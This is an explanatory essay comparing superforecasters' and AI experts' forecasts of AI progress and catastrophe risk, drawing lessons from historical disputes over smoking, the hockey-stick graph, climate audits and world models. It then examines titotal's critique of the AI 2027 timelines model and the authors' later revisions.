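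By spring 2026, superforecasters and AI experts nearly agreed on AI's overall importance. The Forecasting Research Institute had both groups rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters moved about twice as far, which halved the gap. They now gave level 8 a probability of 34% and level 9 a probability of 23%, compared with the experts' 35% and 24%.

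On one measure, superforecasters now expect faster progress than AI experts do. The median superforecaster chose 2028 as the year an AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate, while the median AI expert chose 2030. Superforecasters are also more optimistic about AI's effects. About 70% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of AI experts.

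Superforecasters' AGI forecasts have changed greatly since 2022. In the survey after the XPT, the median superforecaster gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. In 2026, superforecasters gave an 80% chance that most of the LEAP panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, probably by about 2047. LEAP's definition is easier to meet because it covers only non-physical work, and the two panels were not identical. But the difference in wording alone can hardly explain so large a change.

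In the XPT, superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.225%, or 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. If they became certain that AGI would arrive by then and kept their conditional forecast, their overall estimate would rise to 1%, still only half of the 2% that experts in the same survey gave without assuming AGI. Correcting the superforecasters' timelines would therefore close part of the gap, and the rest would depend on what they think happens once AGI exists.

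### LEAP forecasts and later events

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median LEAP expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A comment on the report points out that this meant solving five of 15 problems, so the exact score means little, but the 2030 forecast was clearly too low.

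Forecasts for the end of 2026 went out of date even faster. In the survey of April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters expected that by December the longest software task AI could complete with 80% success would be about three and a half hours long. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes.

Some LEAP questions can't show whether experts or superforecasters forecast AI better, because both groups gave nearly the same answer. In late summer 2025, LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert said 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The experts disagreed far more with one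 another than the groups did. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance, and another quarter gave 10% or less. People with high forecasts cited AI's rapid progress on mathematics tests and the fact that proofs can be checked. Many with low forecasts used a base rate of one solution in 25 years, which gives about 9% by the end of 2027, close to the median. One expert reasoned from how the systems work and wrote that current AI could not do such creative mathematics "at all".

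Participants also read the question differently. Those with high forecasts tended to count any meaningful help from AI, while one with a low forecast noted that the contribution had to be "likely not producible without AI". The Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, so a proof published in 2026 would count toward the 2027 forecast if the question requires only a correct proof, but not if it requires an award.

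A question's resolution terms can also exclude an event that appears to fulfil a forecast. In a survey that closed on 10 June 2026, both groups gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the suspension because Anthropic had already released the models.

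### Harm and catastrophe in the 2026 survey

Both groups think AI will probably cause a smaller disaster by 2050, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. In the same survey, both groups thought that such a disaster, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035. Participants most often expected it to start with errors in critical infrastructure or with a cyberattack. The public was much less worried and gave such a disaster a 35% chance.

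The two groups' agreement about an event on this scale doesn't mean they agree about an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The institute's summary gives only the experts' median forecasts for such a catastrophe, in two scenarios. The median expert puts the chance of one by 2100 at 2% if AI in 2030 is still just a capable assistant, and at 10% if AI can by then match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. In the XPT, the superforecasters gave 2.13% and the AI experts 12% without assuming either scenario.

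The LEAP experts' estimate for slow progress is about the same as the XPT superforecasters' overall estimate, and even their estimate for rapid progress is below that of the XPT's AI experts. Weighting the two LEAP scenarios equally gives a risk of 6%, half of what the XPT's AI experts estimated in 2022. The years between the surveys may explain some of this difference, but so may the choice of experts, since fewer than a quarter of those who answered LEAP's second survey were computer scientists. The gap between experts' and superforecasters' estimates depends a good deal on which experts the organisers invite.

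In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether an AI disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules first. The superforecasters and Carlsmith were furthest apart on much the same question, and the benchmark scores and revenue figures since 2022 don't help answer it.

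## What earlier disputes between fields show about outside criticism

Nobody can yet check who is right about an AI catastrophe, but the outcomes of some older disputes between a field and its outside critics are largely known. The field's main conclusion survived in three of the four disputes below, while most of the critic's points held up in the fourth.

### Smoking and lung cancer

Lung cancer was rare in most rich countries at the start of the twentieth century. It then became much more common among men, and new cases rose about fifteenfold in the UK, according to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*. Researchers considered better diagnosis and car exhaust as explanations, but men had also begun to smoke far more. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared the smoking habits of people with and without lung cancer. They found a ninefold higher risk for smokers,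 even after adjusting for many other differences between the groups, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023).

R. A. Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, objected in 1957 that a hidden gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Smokers would then get more cancer even if cigarettes were harmless, and quitting would save nobody. Fisher was also a geneticist, but he had not worked on lung cancer. He was right that comparing people who chose to smoke with people who didn't can't rule out a hidden difference between them, and nobody had run an experiment that assigned people to smoke.

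In 1959 Jerome Cornfield, also a statistician, and several colleagues asked how strong such a gene would have to be. Suppose that smoking has no effect at all. A share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers carry the gene. Carriers have a risk r₁ of lung cancer and everyone else has a lower risk r₀, whether or not they smoke. The average risk among smokers is r₀ + p₁(r₁ − r₀), because everyone has at least the risk r₀ and carriers have the extra risk as well. The same reasoning for non-smokers gives r₀ + p₀(r₁ − r₀). The ratio that researchers observe is therefore:

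RR = [r₀ + p₁(r₁ − r₀)] / [r₀ + p₀(r₁ − r₀)]

This ratio can never exceed p₁/p₀. To see why, write the claim RR ≤ p₁/p₀ without fractions:

p₀r₀ + p₀p₁(r₁ − r₀) ≤ p₁r₀ + p₁p₀(r₁ − r₀)

The second term is the same on both sides, so it cancels and leaves p₀r₀ ≤ p₁r₀. That is true because smokers carry the gene more often. If the observed ratio is 9, then:

p₁/p₀ ≥ 9

A gene that fully explained smokers' ninefold risk would have to be "at least nine-fold more prevalent among cigarette smokers than among non-smokers", as Cornfield and colleagues wrote in a passage quoted in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (2026). It would also have to multiply a carrier's risk by at least nine, since smokers' average risk can't be above the carriers' risk and non-smokers' average risk can't be below the non-carriers' risk.

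The gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nine times is enough only if nobody without the gene ever gets lung cancer. If the gene instead multiplies the risk by 20 and 5% of non-smokers carry it, 87% of smokers would have to carry it, which is more than 17 times the share among non-smokers. *Semiparametric sensitivity analysis* (2021) quotes Cornfield and colleagues on a hidden cause this strong: "no such agent has been found or suggested".

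Later studies confirmed the link between smoking and lung cancer. The US Surgeon General's 1964 report combined seven studies that followed smokers and non-smokers over time. Across these studies, smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* describes how the report's committee dealt with two studies by the American Tobacco Company that had found no extra deaths among its workers. The company had compared its workers, many of them heavy smokers, with the general population, which includes people too ill to work. It also had no record of which workers smoked.

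Geneticists eventually found variants of the kind Fisher had imagined, which affect both smoking and lung cancer. But among people who smoke the same amount, those with two copies of such a variant have only about 1.7 times the odds of lung cancer of those with none. By Cornfield's reasoning, this could inflate the apparent effect of smoking by a factor of 1.7 at most, which would still leave smokers with more than five times the risk of nonsmokers.

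A careful reader could have doubted Fisher's explanation even before 1959, because a gene can't spread through a population fast enough to make a cancer fifteen times as common within a few decades. Korteweg (1956), in *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations*, accepted that mathematical proof would never be possible, but asked for strong signs that smoking was an important cause and good reason to think that nothing else was the main one. He noted that every attempt to show smoking was not to blame had so far failed. Fisher's criticism was incomplete because he named a possible fault without estimating how much of the ninefold risk it could explain.

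### The hockey stick

Reliable thermometer records from enough places go back only about 150 years. To estimate earlier temperatures, climate scientists use proxies such as tree rings, corals and ice cores. In 1998 and 1999 Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes combined many proxies into a graph of the Northern Hemisphere's temperature over the past thousand years. It showed a long, slow decline followed by a sharp rise in the twentieth century, so people called it the "hockey stick". The three scientists concluded that the late twentieth century was the warmest period of the millennium, and that the 1990s were probably the warmest decade and 1998 the warmest year.

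The critics were Stephen McIntyre, who worked in mineral exploration, and the economist Ross McKitrick. In *Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance* (2005), they attacked one step in the calculation. Mann's team had used principal component analysis to reduce many North American tree-ring records to a few series. Each series, or component, is a weighted combination of the records, and the first component uses the weights that capture the most variation in them.

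Variation here means the average squared distance from zero, so analysts normally start by subtracting each record's average over its whole length. Mann's team instead subtracted its average for 1902 to 1980. In an invented example, a tree-ring record is 0 from 1400 to 1901 and 1 from 1902 to 1980. Its average over all 581 years is 0.14, and subtracting that gives an average squared distance from zero of 0.12. Its average since 1902 is 1, and subtracting that puts the first 502 years at −1 and raises the average squared distance to 0.86, so the record appears to vary about seven times as much. If a record's average for 1902 to 1980 matched its long-run average, its measured variation would not change. Subtracting the later average therefore gives extra weight to records shaped like hockey sticks, pointing either up or down.

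McIntyre and McKitrick tested the procedure on random data. They generated 10,000 sets of 70 artificial records with no trend, in which each year tended to resemble the years before it, as in real tree rings. The first component had a hockey-stick shape in 15.3% of the sets with normal centring and in more than 99% with the team's centring. In the real data, 15 sites with bristlecone and foxtail pines accounted for 93% of the variation in the first component. One bristlecone site, Sheep Mountain, had 390 times the weight of the least-weighted site. With normal centring, the pattern from these pines appeared only in the fourth component.

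The fault was real, but random data can't show how much it changed the temperature graph. In his blog post *On Yet Another False Claim by McIntyre and McKitrick* (2005), Mann rejected the charge that the centring had created the hockey stick. The climate scientist Peter Huybers gave a more useful answer in *Comment on "Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance"* (2005), agreeing in part with each side. He measured how far the first component's twentieth-century average stood above its long-run average, in standard deviations. The original procedure gave 1.6 and the critics' gave 0.3. Huybers thought both were biased, the critics' because they had not put the records on a common scale. The procedure he considered standard gave 0.8. When he simply averaged the records, the choice of procedure hardly mattered.

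Huybers also found a mistake in McIntyre and McKitrick's second argument, that the reconstruction for the early fifteenth century was statistically insignificant. They had used random records to calculate how high a meaningless reconstruction could score by luck, but had not scaled those records to match the thermometer data. This raised the score needed for significance from about 0 to about 0.6, above the original reconstruction's 0.51. McIntyre and McKitrick published a reply defending their work.

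In *Robustness of the Mann, Bradley, Hughes reconstruction of Northern Hemisphere surface temperatures*, Wahl and Ammann (2007) redid the whole reconstruction with and without the disputed steps. They found that the centring made little difference as long as they kept enough components to retain the climate information in the records. The changes they thought justified would raise the reconstructed temperatures for the early fifteenth century by only 0.05 to 0.10 degrees.

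At the request of Congress, a National Research Council committee that included both statisticians and climate scientists examined the dispute. Its report, *Surface Temperature Reconstructions for the Last 2,000 Years* (2006), expressed high confidence that the last few decades of the twentieth century were warmer than any comparable period in 400 years. The committee had less confidence about the years from 900 to 1600, and called the claim about the whole millennium "plausible". It had even less confidence in the claims about the 1990s and 1998.

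The committee did not recommend the off-centre method, but found that it did not appear to influence the results unduly, since reconstructions made without principal components looked similar. It was more concerned that, before the sixteenth century, the reconstruction depended heavily on trees from one region of the western United States. It also found that published reconstructions in general had understated their uncertainty. The critics had helped expose both problems. However, judging whether bristlecone pines are a reliable guide to past temperatures takes knowledge of trees as well as of statistics.

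Later reconstructions supported the main conclusion. *Consistent multidecadal variability in global temperature reconstructions and simulations* (2019) applied seven statistical methods to a worldwide collection of proxies covering 2,000 years and found that the largest warming trends lasting 20 years or more came in the second half of the twentieth century. In its 2021 *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) concluded with high confidence that the world has warmed faster since 1970 than in any other 50-year period in at least 2,000 years.

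The claim about 1998 remains weaker. *2023 summer warmth unparalleled over the past 2,000 years* (Esper, Torbenson and Büntgen, 2024) covers summers on land north of the tropics. It puts 1998 at 1.49°C above the average for 1850 to 1900. Its best estimate for 1061, one of the warmest medieval summers, is 0.72°C, but the true figure could have been as high as 1.53°C. So 1998 was probably warmer, as Mann's team had concluded, but these data can't establish it. The summer of 2023, at 2.07°C, was well above the range for any summer before thermometer records began.

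Instead of settling the argument about centring, a reader in 2005 only needed to check whether anyone had found the same shape without principal components. At least one group had published such a reconstruction in 2000. But reconstructions of the early centuries often share the same few proxies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Climate forecasts and polar bears

The third dispute is the closest to the one over AI because the critics were specialists in forecasting. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the world would warm by about 0.2°C per decade over the next two decades. The same year, Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong audited the IPCC's forecasting methods against 140 principles drawn from forecasting research. They found enough information to judge 89 of the principles and decided that the IPCC had violated 72 of those. They and the astrophysicist Willie Soon later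 proposed a simple benchmark forecast, that the global temperature would not change.

Armstrong, Green and Soon also audited the forecasts behind a proposal to list polar bears as a threatened species in the United States. Government scientists had written nine reports for that decision, predicting that shrinking sea ice would greatly reduce the number of bears. In *Polar Bear Population Forecasts*, Armstrong and his coauthors complain that none of the nine cited sources on scientific forecasting methods, and they assess the two most relevant reports against the principles.

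Amstrup, Caswell and colleagues (2009) replied in *Rebuttal of "Polar bear population forecasts"* that the alleged violations were either incorrect or came from misconceptions about the Arctic, polar bear biology, or statistical and mathematical methods. They also argued that the principles were too ambiguous and subjective to be a basis for auditing science. The scientists were defending their own work, so their reply alone doesn't settle the dispute. But an auditor who misunderstands how bears depend on ice can't reliably tell whether a forecast used the relevant information, even with a good list of principles.

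According to Allan and colleagues, the decade from 2011 to 2020 was 0.19°C warmer than the decade from 2003 to 2012, which is centred on the beginning of 2008, shortly after the first audit. A forecast of no change was therefore 0.19°C too low over the eight years between the midpoints of the two decades. The IPCC's rate of 0.2°C per decade implies 0.16°C of warming over the same period, which was 0.03°C too low.

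Green, Armstrong and Soon chose the no-change rule as their benchmark because they had tested it on temperature records since 1850 and found an average error of only 0.18°C over 20 years. But greenhouse gases rose slowly for much of that time, so the rule's past accuracy was a poor guide to a period in which they rose quickly. Assuming no change, which did well on many XPT questions, works best when nothing is pushing a quantity steadily in one direction.

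The forecasts about polar bears are harder to judge because they extend decades into the future. Allan and colleagues report that the Arctic's sea ice area in September fell by about 40% between the 1980s and the 2010s. This supports the forecasts' assumption that the ice would keep shrinking, but it doesn't show that the scientists correctly predicted how the bears would respond.

Even in 2007, a reader could have seen that counting violated principles doesn't measure how wrong a forecast is. Ignoring the forecasting literature is a fault, but the auditors did not show that it led to a particular error in the projected warming. A reader could also have asked why temperatures should stop rising while the concentration of greenhouse gases kept increasing. The auditors would have had a stronger case if they had shown how much following one of their principles changed the IPCC's figure.

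### The world models and Nordhaus

Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *World Dynamics* in 1971. It describes a computer model of the world in which population, capital, farming, natural resources and pollution influence one another. In most runs, growth continued until resources ran short or pollution built up, and population then fell during the twenty-first century. A team led by Dennis and Donella Meadows built a more detailed model in the same style for *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which made the idea famous.

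The economist William Nordhaus attacked Forrester's book in a 1973 paper called *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data*. He complained that Forrester had assumed the relationships in the model rather than estimating them from evidence. For example, he argued that the model made population grow faster as people became richer, although birth rates were lower in richer countries. The model also left out technological progress and had no prices to make people use less of a scarce material or find a substitute. When Nordhaus changed some of these assumptions, the model no longer predicted a collapse.

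In such a model, a small change in the assumption about technology can make the difference between collapse and endless growth. Suppose the world has enough of a mineral to last 250 years at today's rate of use. If use grows by 3% a year, the mineral will run out in about 70 years. But if technology also reduces the amount needed for each unit of output by 4% a year, total use will fall by about 1% a year. All future use will then add up to only about 100 years' worth at today's rate, so the mineral will never run out.

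In a reply almost as long as the criticism, Forrester argued that Nordhaus had compared real birth rates with only one relationship in the model, which also makes births depend on food supply, crowding and pollution. He said the model fitted Nordhaus's own data when all these influences were combined. Ugo Bardi's *The Limits to Growth Revisited* (2011), which sides with the modellers, points out that Nordhaus's attack on Forrester's book was in effect an attack on *The Limits to Growth* too. Forrester was right that a critic should judge the model as a whole. But his answer on births didn't provide evidence for the model's other relationships, or explain why the result should depend so heavily on leaving out new technology.

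Nordhaus's main points have held up well so far. Women had nearly five children on average around 1970 and now have fewer than two and a half, while average income has more than doubled. Shortages of some materials have raised prices and encouraged people to look for new deposits and substitutes, and resource depletion has not caused a general collapse.

Supporters of the models can fairly reply that most of the predicted decline was due in the twenty-first century, and that the early part of a collapse scenario looks like ordinary growth. The world's use of raw materials has roughly tripled since 1970, so technology has not reduced total use as it does in the mineral example. Prices also did little to limit carbon dioxide pollution for decades. *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*, by the blogger eoinaldo, quotes the environmental scientist Johan Rockström praising Dennis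 Meadows and warning that the world is still on "a pathway to disaster". Rockström also recalls Meadows insisting that the team was not making predictions. If it was not, the absence of a collapse does not refute the models, but a good match with events cannot strongly support them either.

Nordhaus's success here doesn't make him right about everything. He later built economic models of climate change, and some critics now accuse him of misusing climate science to justify a low estimate of the damage from warming. Their complaint resembles his own about Forrester, that a smooth curve in a model can conceal a lack of evidence.

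A reader in 1973 could have checked Nordhaus's central point without knowing who was right about the future. Forrester had published his equations, so anyone with a computer could change an assumption and see what happened. Nordhaus was the most successful critic of the four, and he was only partly an outsider. He had not built models like Forrester's, but he had the relevant expertise on prices and technology, while Forrester was an engineer writing about economic growth and population.

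### Four questions to ask of an outside criticism

These disputes suggest asking whether the fault is real, whether the conclusion still holds after someone corrects the fault, whether independent evidence supports the conclusion, and whether the critic's alternative fits the facts.

| Dispute | Is the fault real? | Does the conclusion survive correction? | Does independent evidence support it? | Does the critic's alternative fit? |
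|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Yes, a hidden gene was possible | Yes, no plausible gene was strong enough | Yes, from studies that followed smokers over time | No, the known variants have too small an effect |
| Hockey stick | Yes, the centring favoured one shape | Mostly, with less certainty before 1600 | Yes, though some reconstructions share data | No, for an unusually warm fifteenth century |
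| Climate forecasts | Unclear, since the audit counted violations | Yes for warming; still open for polar bears | Yes, from temperatures since 2007 | No, the forecast of no change was too low |
| World models | Yes, key relationships lacked data | No, the collapse depended on the assumptions | Not so far | Mostly, though the long run is still open |

A real fault in a study does not by itself refute the study's main conclusion. Fisher, McIntyre and McKitrick all found real faults, and the main conclusion survived each time. Defenders are also wrong to treat a sound conclusion as proof that there was no fault. Mann's team was right about recent warming, but the way it centred its data was still wrong, and the dispute led other scientists to examine how uncertain the estimates for the early centuries were.

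The best way to find out whether a conclusion still holds is to correct the fault and recalculate. Cornfield did this with algebra, Wahl and Ammann by rebuilding a reconstruction, and Nordhaus by changing a model's assumptions. When nobody can do this, readers should be wary of critics who call the fault fatal and of defenders who say it makes no difference. A correction may also affect some conclusions more than others. The National Research Council accepted most of the case for recent warming but gave little support to the claim about 1998, because an average over several decades is less uncertain than the figure for a single year.

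A dispute over a study's method can matter much less when independent evidence supports the same conclusion. By 1964 the case against smoking no longer depended on Doll and Hill's study, so even a serious mistake in it would not have overturned that case. The National Research Council pointed out that the case for human-caused warming did not depend mainly on the hockey stick graph either. But ten research groups that all use the same bristlecone pine data provide little more evidence than one group, and the same is true of experts who take their views from one another.

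A critic doesn't have to offer an alternative, since someone can find an error in a calculation without knowing the right answer. In Climate Audit's *Reply to Huybers #1* (2005), McIntyre complained of "disinformation" about a "supposed" temperature reconstruction by him and McKitrick. But Wahl and Ammann found two versions of one in the pair's papers and concluded that neither had statistical or climatological merit. In both, the fifteenth century could have been warmer than the twentieth. When a critic's alternative fails, the original fault remains, but a reader who gives up the field's conclusion has no good reason to adopt the critic's instead.

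The same questions apply to both sides of the dispute over AI. An AI researcher who objects that superforecasters have never trained a model is in much the same position as Fisher. The superforecasters do lack that knowledge, but the researcher still has to show how much the gap changes their estimate. A forecaster who complains that a safety argument ignores base rates is in Green and Armstrong's position, and has to show which base rate the argument should have used and how it would change the result.

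The comparison with smoking and climate makes AI researchers' claims look more testable than they are. Doctors could count deaths among smokers, and climate scientists could wait for new temperature readings. Nobody can check an estimate of the risk of extinction from AI in that way, so both Carlsmith's argument and the superforecasters' case for a lower figure look more like Forrester's model than like Doll and Hill's study.

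### Why famous cases can't give a success rate

Outside critics were right in about a quarter of these disputes, but that is not a reliable estimate of how often they are right in general, because people remember the disputes that make good stories. Suppose outsiders make 1,000 serious criticisms and 100 are right. If later writers retell half of the correct ones, as stories of neglected genius, and only one in a hundred of the others, readers will hear about 50 successes and 9 failures. Outsiders will seem to be right 85% of the time when the true figure is 10%. If writers instead preferred stories about foolish critics, outsiders would seem to be right less often than they are.

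Hindsight also makes the clues look more obvious than they were. Now that we know smoking causes cancer, the fifteenfold rise in cases looks decisive, but in 1950 better diagnosis was a reasonable explanation for some of it. To estimate how often outside critics are right, someone would have to list criticisms when critics first make them, including the dull ones, and check years later which were right.

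## Checking technical criticism of AI forecasts

The four questions drawn from disputes over smoking, climate and economic growth also apply to criticism of AI forecasts. The most thorough such criticism concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI companies automate their own research during 2027 and soon have superintelligent systems. The authors, who include Eli Lifland and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, presented 2027 as a plausible date, though their own median dates were later. They also released a computer model to support it. In June a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which criticises the model's code in detail.

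### A curve that reaches infinity

The model estimates when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions extends METR's graph of AI systems' time horizons, meaning the length of task they can complete, in this case with 80% success. It starts at 15 minutes and runs until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland put that horizon at ten years, while another forecaster on the team put it at a month and a half.

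If the horizon doubles every 4.5 months, it grows exponentially. The forecasters gave about equal weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second about 4.1, the third about 3.6, and so on. The time needed for n doublings is:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 45 months. The curve therefore passes every finite horizon, even a billion years, before month 45, which falls around the start of 2029. After that date the formula has no meaningful answer. When titotal entered 2030, it returned a complex number.

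The table shows how many months the horizon takes to reach each forecaster's threshold, assuming a 2,000-hour working year and ignoring any help AI gives to AI research.

| Assumptions | 1.5 months of work | 10 years of work | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at 15 minutes, every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 | 73 | Never |
| Start at 15 minutes, each doubling 10% shorter | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| Start at 15 nanoseconds, each doubling 10% shorter | 44.6 | 44.8 | 45 |

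The last row starts from a horizon 60 billion times shorter, yet it reaches ten years of work only eight months later. On an exponential curve, the same change would delay that point by more than 13 years. A Reddit user who ran the actual simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds found that the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

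This criticism shows that the date depends mostly on two guesses, the 4.5 months for the first doubling and the 10% by which each later doubling shortens. If each doubling were only 5% shorter than the last, the curve would reach infinity after 90 months instead of 45. The original model included uncertainty about the first guess but not the second. This doesn't prove the curve wrong, since the model stops at the threshold and a formula can be useful over a short range.

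The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* answers the objection about the starting horizon. It argues that the doubling time should depend on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. With the project's numbers, the doubling just before 15 minutes would have taken 5 months, the one before that 5.6 months, and so on. Getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes would then take about 160 years. This answers that objection well, but it doesn't support the choice of 10% as the amount by which each doubling time shrinks.

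Past data can't settle that choice either. titotal fitted two curves closely to METR's 11 data points. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months for that year. He then drew six curves that someone could defend by finding a reason to ignore the points that didn't fit. Their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from mid-2026 to never.

### Which faults the authors accepted

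The model also assumes that AI speeds up AI research, by a factor of about 1.1 at the start and 8.5 once a superhuman coder exists. titotal tested this part of the model by running it backwards and got a factor of about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean researchers were working much more slowly than they would have without AI.

The forecasters traced this to a bug. For the point halfway to a superhuman coder, the code took the geometric mean of the two factors, √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.1. Lifland had meant to average only the extra speed, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.9. Correcting this made the model's median date nine months later. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, thinks titotal sometimes went too far in demanding that the model match the past. But here, comparing the model with the past exposed an error the forecasters had missed.

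| Alleged fault | The authors' response |
|---|---|
| The speed-up from AI makes no sense when run backwards | Accepted as a bug |
| A widely shared graph did not come from the model | Accepted; they revised it and later found another bug in it |
| An argument for the superexponential curve, about delays before release, points the other way | Accepted and removed |
| The model ignores a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks | Accepted that the write-up was unclear; they dropped RE-Bench from the next model |
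| The 10% has no range of uncertainty | Lifland had already added one in an updated model |
| The superexponential curve gets too much weight | Rejected; they now think it deserved more than the 45% Lifland gave it |
| The model is too complicated for so few data points | Mostly rejected |

Their main argument for the superexponential curve is that a time horizon compares AI with people, so an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if such an AI ever exists, growth must at some point have been faster than exponential. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the curve bends upward early enough for a superhuman coder to arrive in 2027. When Lifland estimated how much easier successive doublings become, without looking at what his answers implied for the model, he got about 7% per doubling between tasks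 of hours and tasks of weeks, and about 30% between weeks and years. He concluded that the model's curve rises too fast for short tasks.

The AI Futures Project paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Correcting all the problems they had found, and a few that the authors had found, moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder in this version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The faults were real and changed the forecast considerably, but 2027 remained plausible, and a 30% chance would still be a reason to prepare.

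Lifland first replied that the criticism would not move the authors' overall median much, but he later edited the reply to say that it might. Authors who admit a fault can still misjudge how much it matters.

titotal says that he is "certainly no expert" on AI. He didn't need to be one to read about 300 lines of code, because computational physicists build and check such models for a living. He sent Lifland a draft to check for factual errors, published the code for his graphs, and withdrew a charge that the authors had left a parameter out of their write-up. He also declined to judge some estimates that depended on knowing how AI companies work. *AI 2027* had reached a huge audience by then, but few people had checked the model this closely. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another reader recalls distrusting the superexponential curve enough to set its probability to about zero,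 but still missing how strange it was.

He is also confident that a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself explosively without more computing power, won't work. But he doesn't argue for this in the critique, and checking someone else's code gives little support for it.

### The successor model and later events

The AI Futures Project released a new model at the end of 2025. *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that its dates for a superhuman coder are three to five years later than the old model's. About two of the full five years came from a smaller speed-up from AI before it can fully automate coding, the part of the model that titotal had run backwards. Besides fixing the bug, the team found that they had ignored diminishing returns, where each software improvement tends to take more work than the last. They attributed about a year each to slower growth in computing power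 and staff, the computing needed for experiments, and revised estimates of other quantities. They say these improvements to the model changed their views more than new evidence did.

The new AI Futures Model still depended heavily on how quickly doublings get easier. METR's research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing this one number could move the date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The note's model uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model.

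In 2026 the authors' forecast dates moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, and they later raised that figure to about 75%.

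In August they wrote that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses" and added two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled programmers' speed, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that fully automated coding would correspond to a speedup factor of 20. The extra speed would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. But it is hard to say how much AI helps today. The same calculation gives 13 months if it starts from the average speedup factor of 4 that Anthropic's employees reported in a survey, and 44 months if it starts from 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as a lower bound.

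All three methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found encouraging. However, the same few people chose the numbers for each method, and they admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

Then in November METR published an investigation of Anthropic. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been gaining points on a combined set of tests 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, which implies that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast.

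In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that an AI-driven speed-up of this size is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expect an AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

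The new forecast is thus closer to the old model's uncorrected median of August 2027 than to the corrected one of November 2029. If a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, the old model will have given roughly the right date despite its bug. But the new forecast relies mainly on measured progress at one company, so it doesn't show that the old curve was right.

METR's own time horizons are a more direct test of that curve. By the end of May 2026, 14 months after the simulation's starting date, METR had published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The superexponential curve gives about 2 hours 50 minutes for that date, before any speed-up from AI research. A constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives 2 hours 10 minutes, and METR's original long-run trend, a doubling every seven months, gives only an hour. Growth was faster than the long-run trend, as the forecast predicted, while titotal had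 warned that the recent acceleration might be temporary. But a constant doubling time of just under four months would fit the new result as well as the superexponential curve does, so his objection to the shape of the curve still stands.

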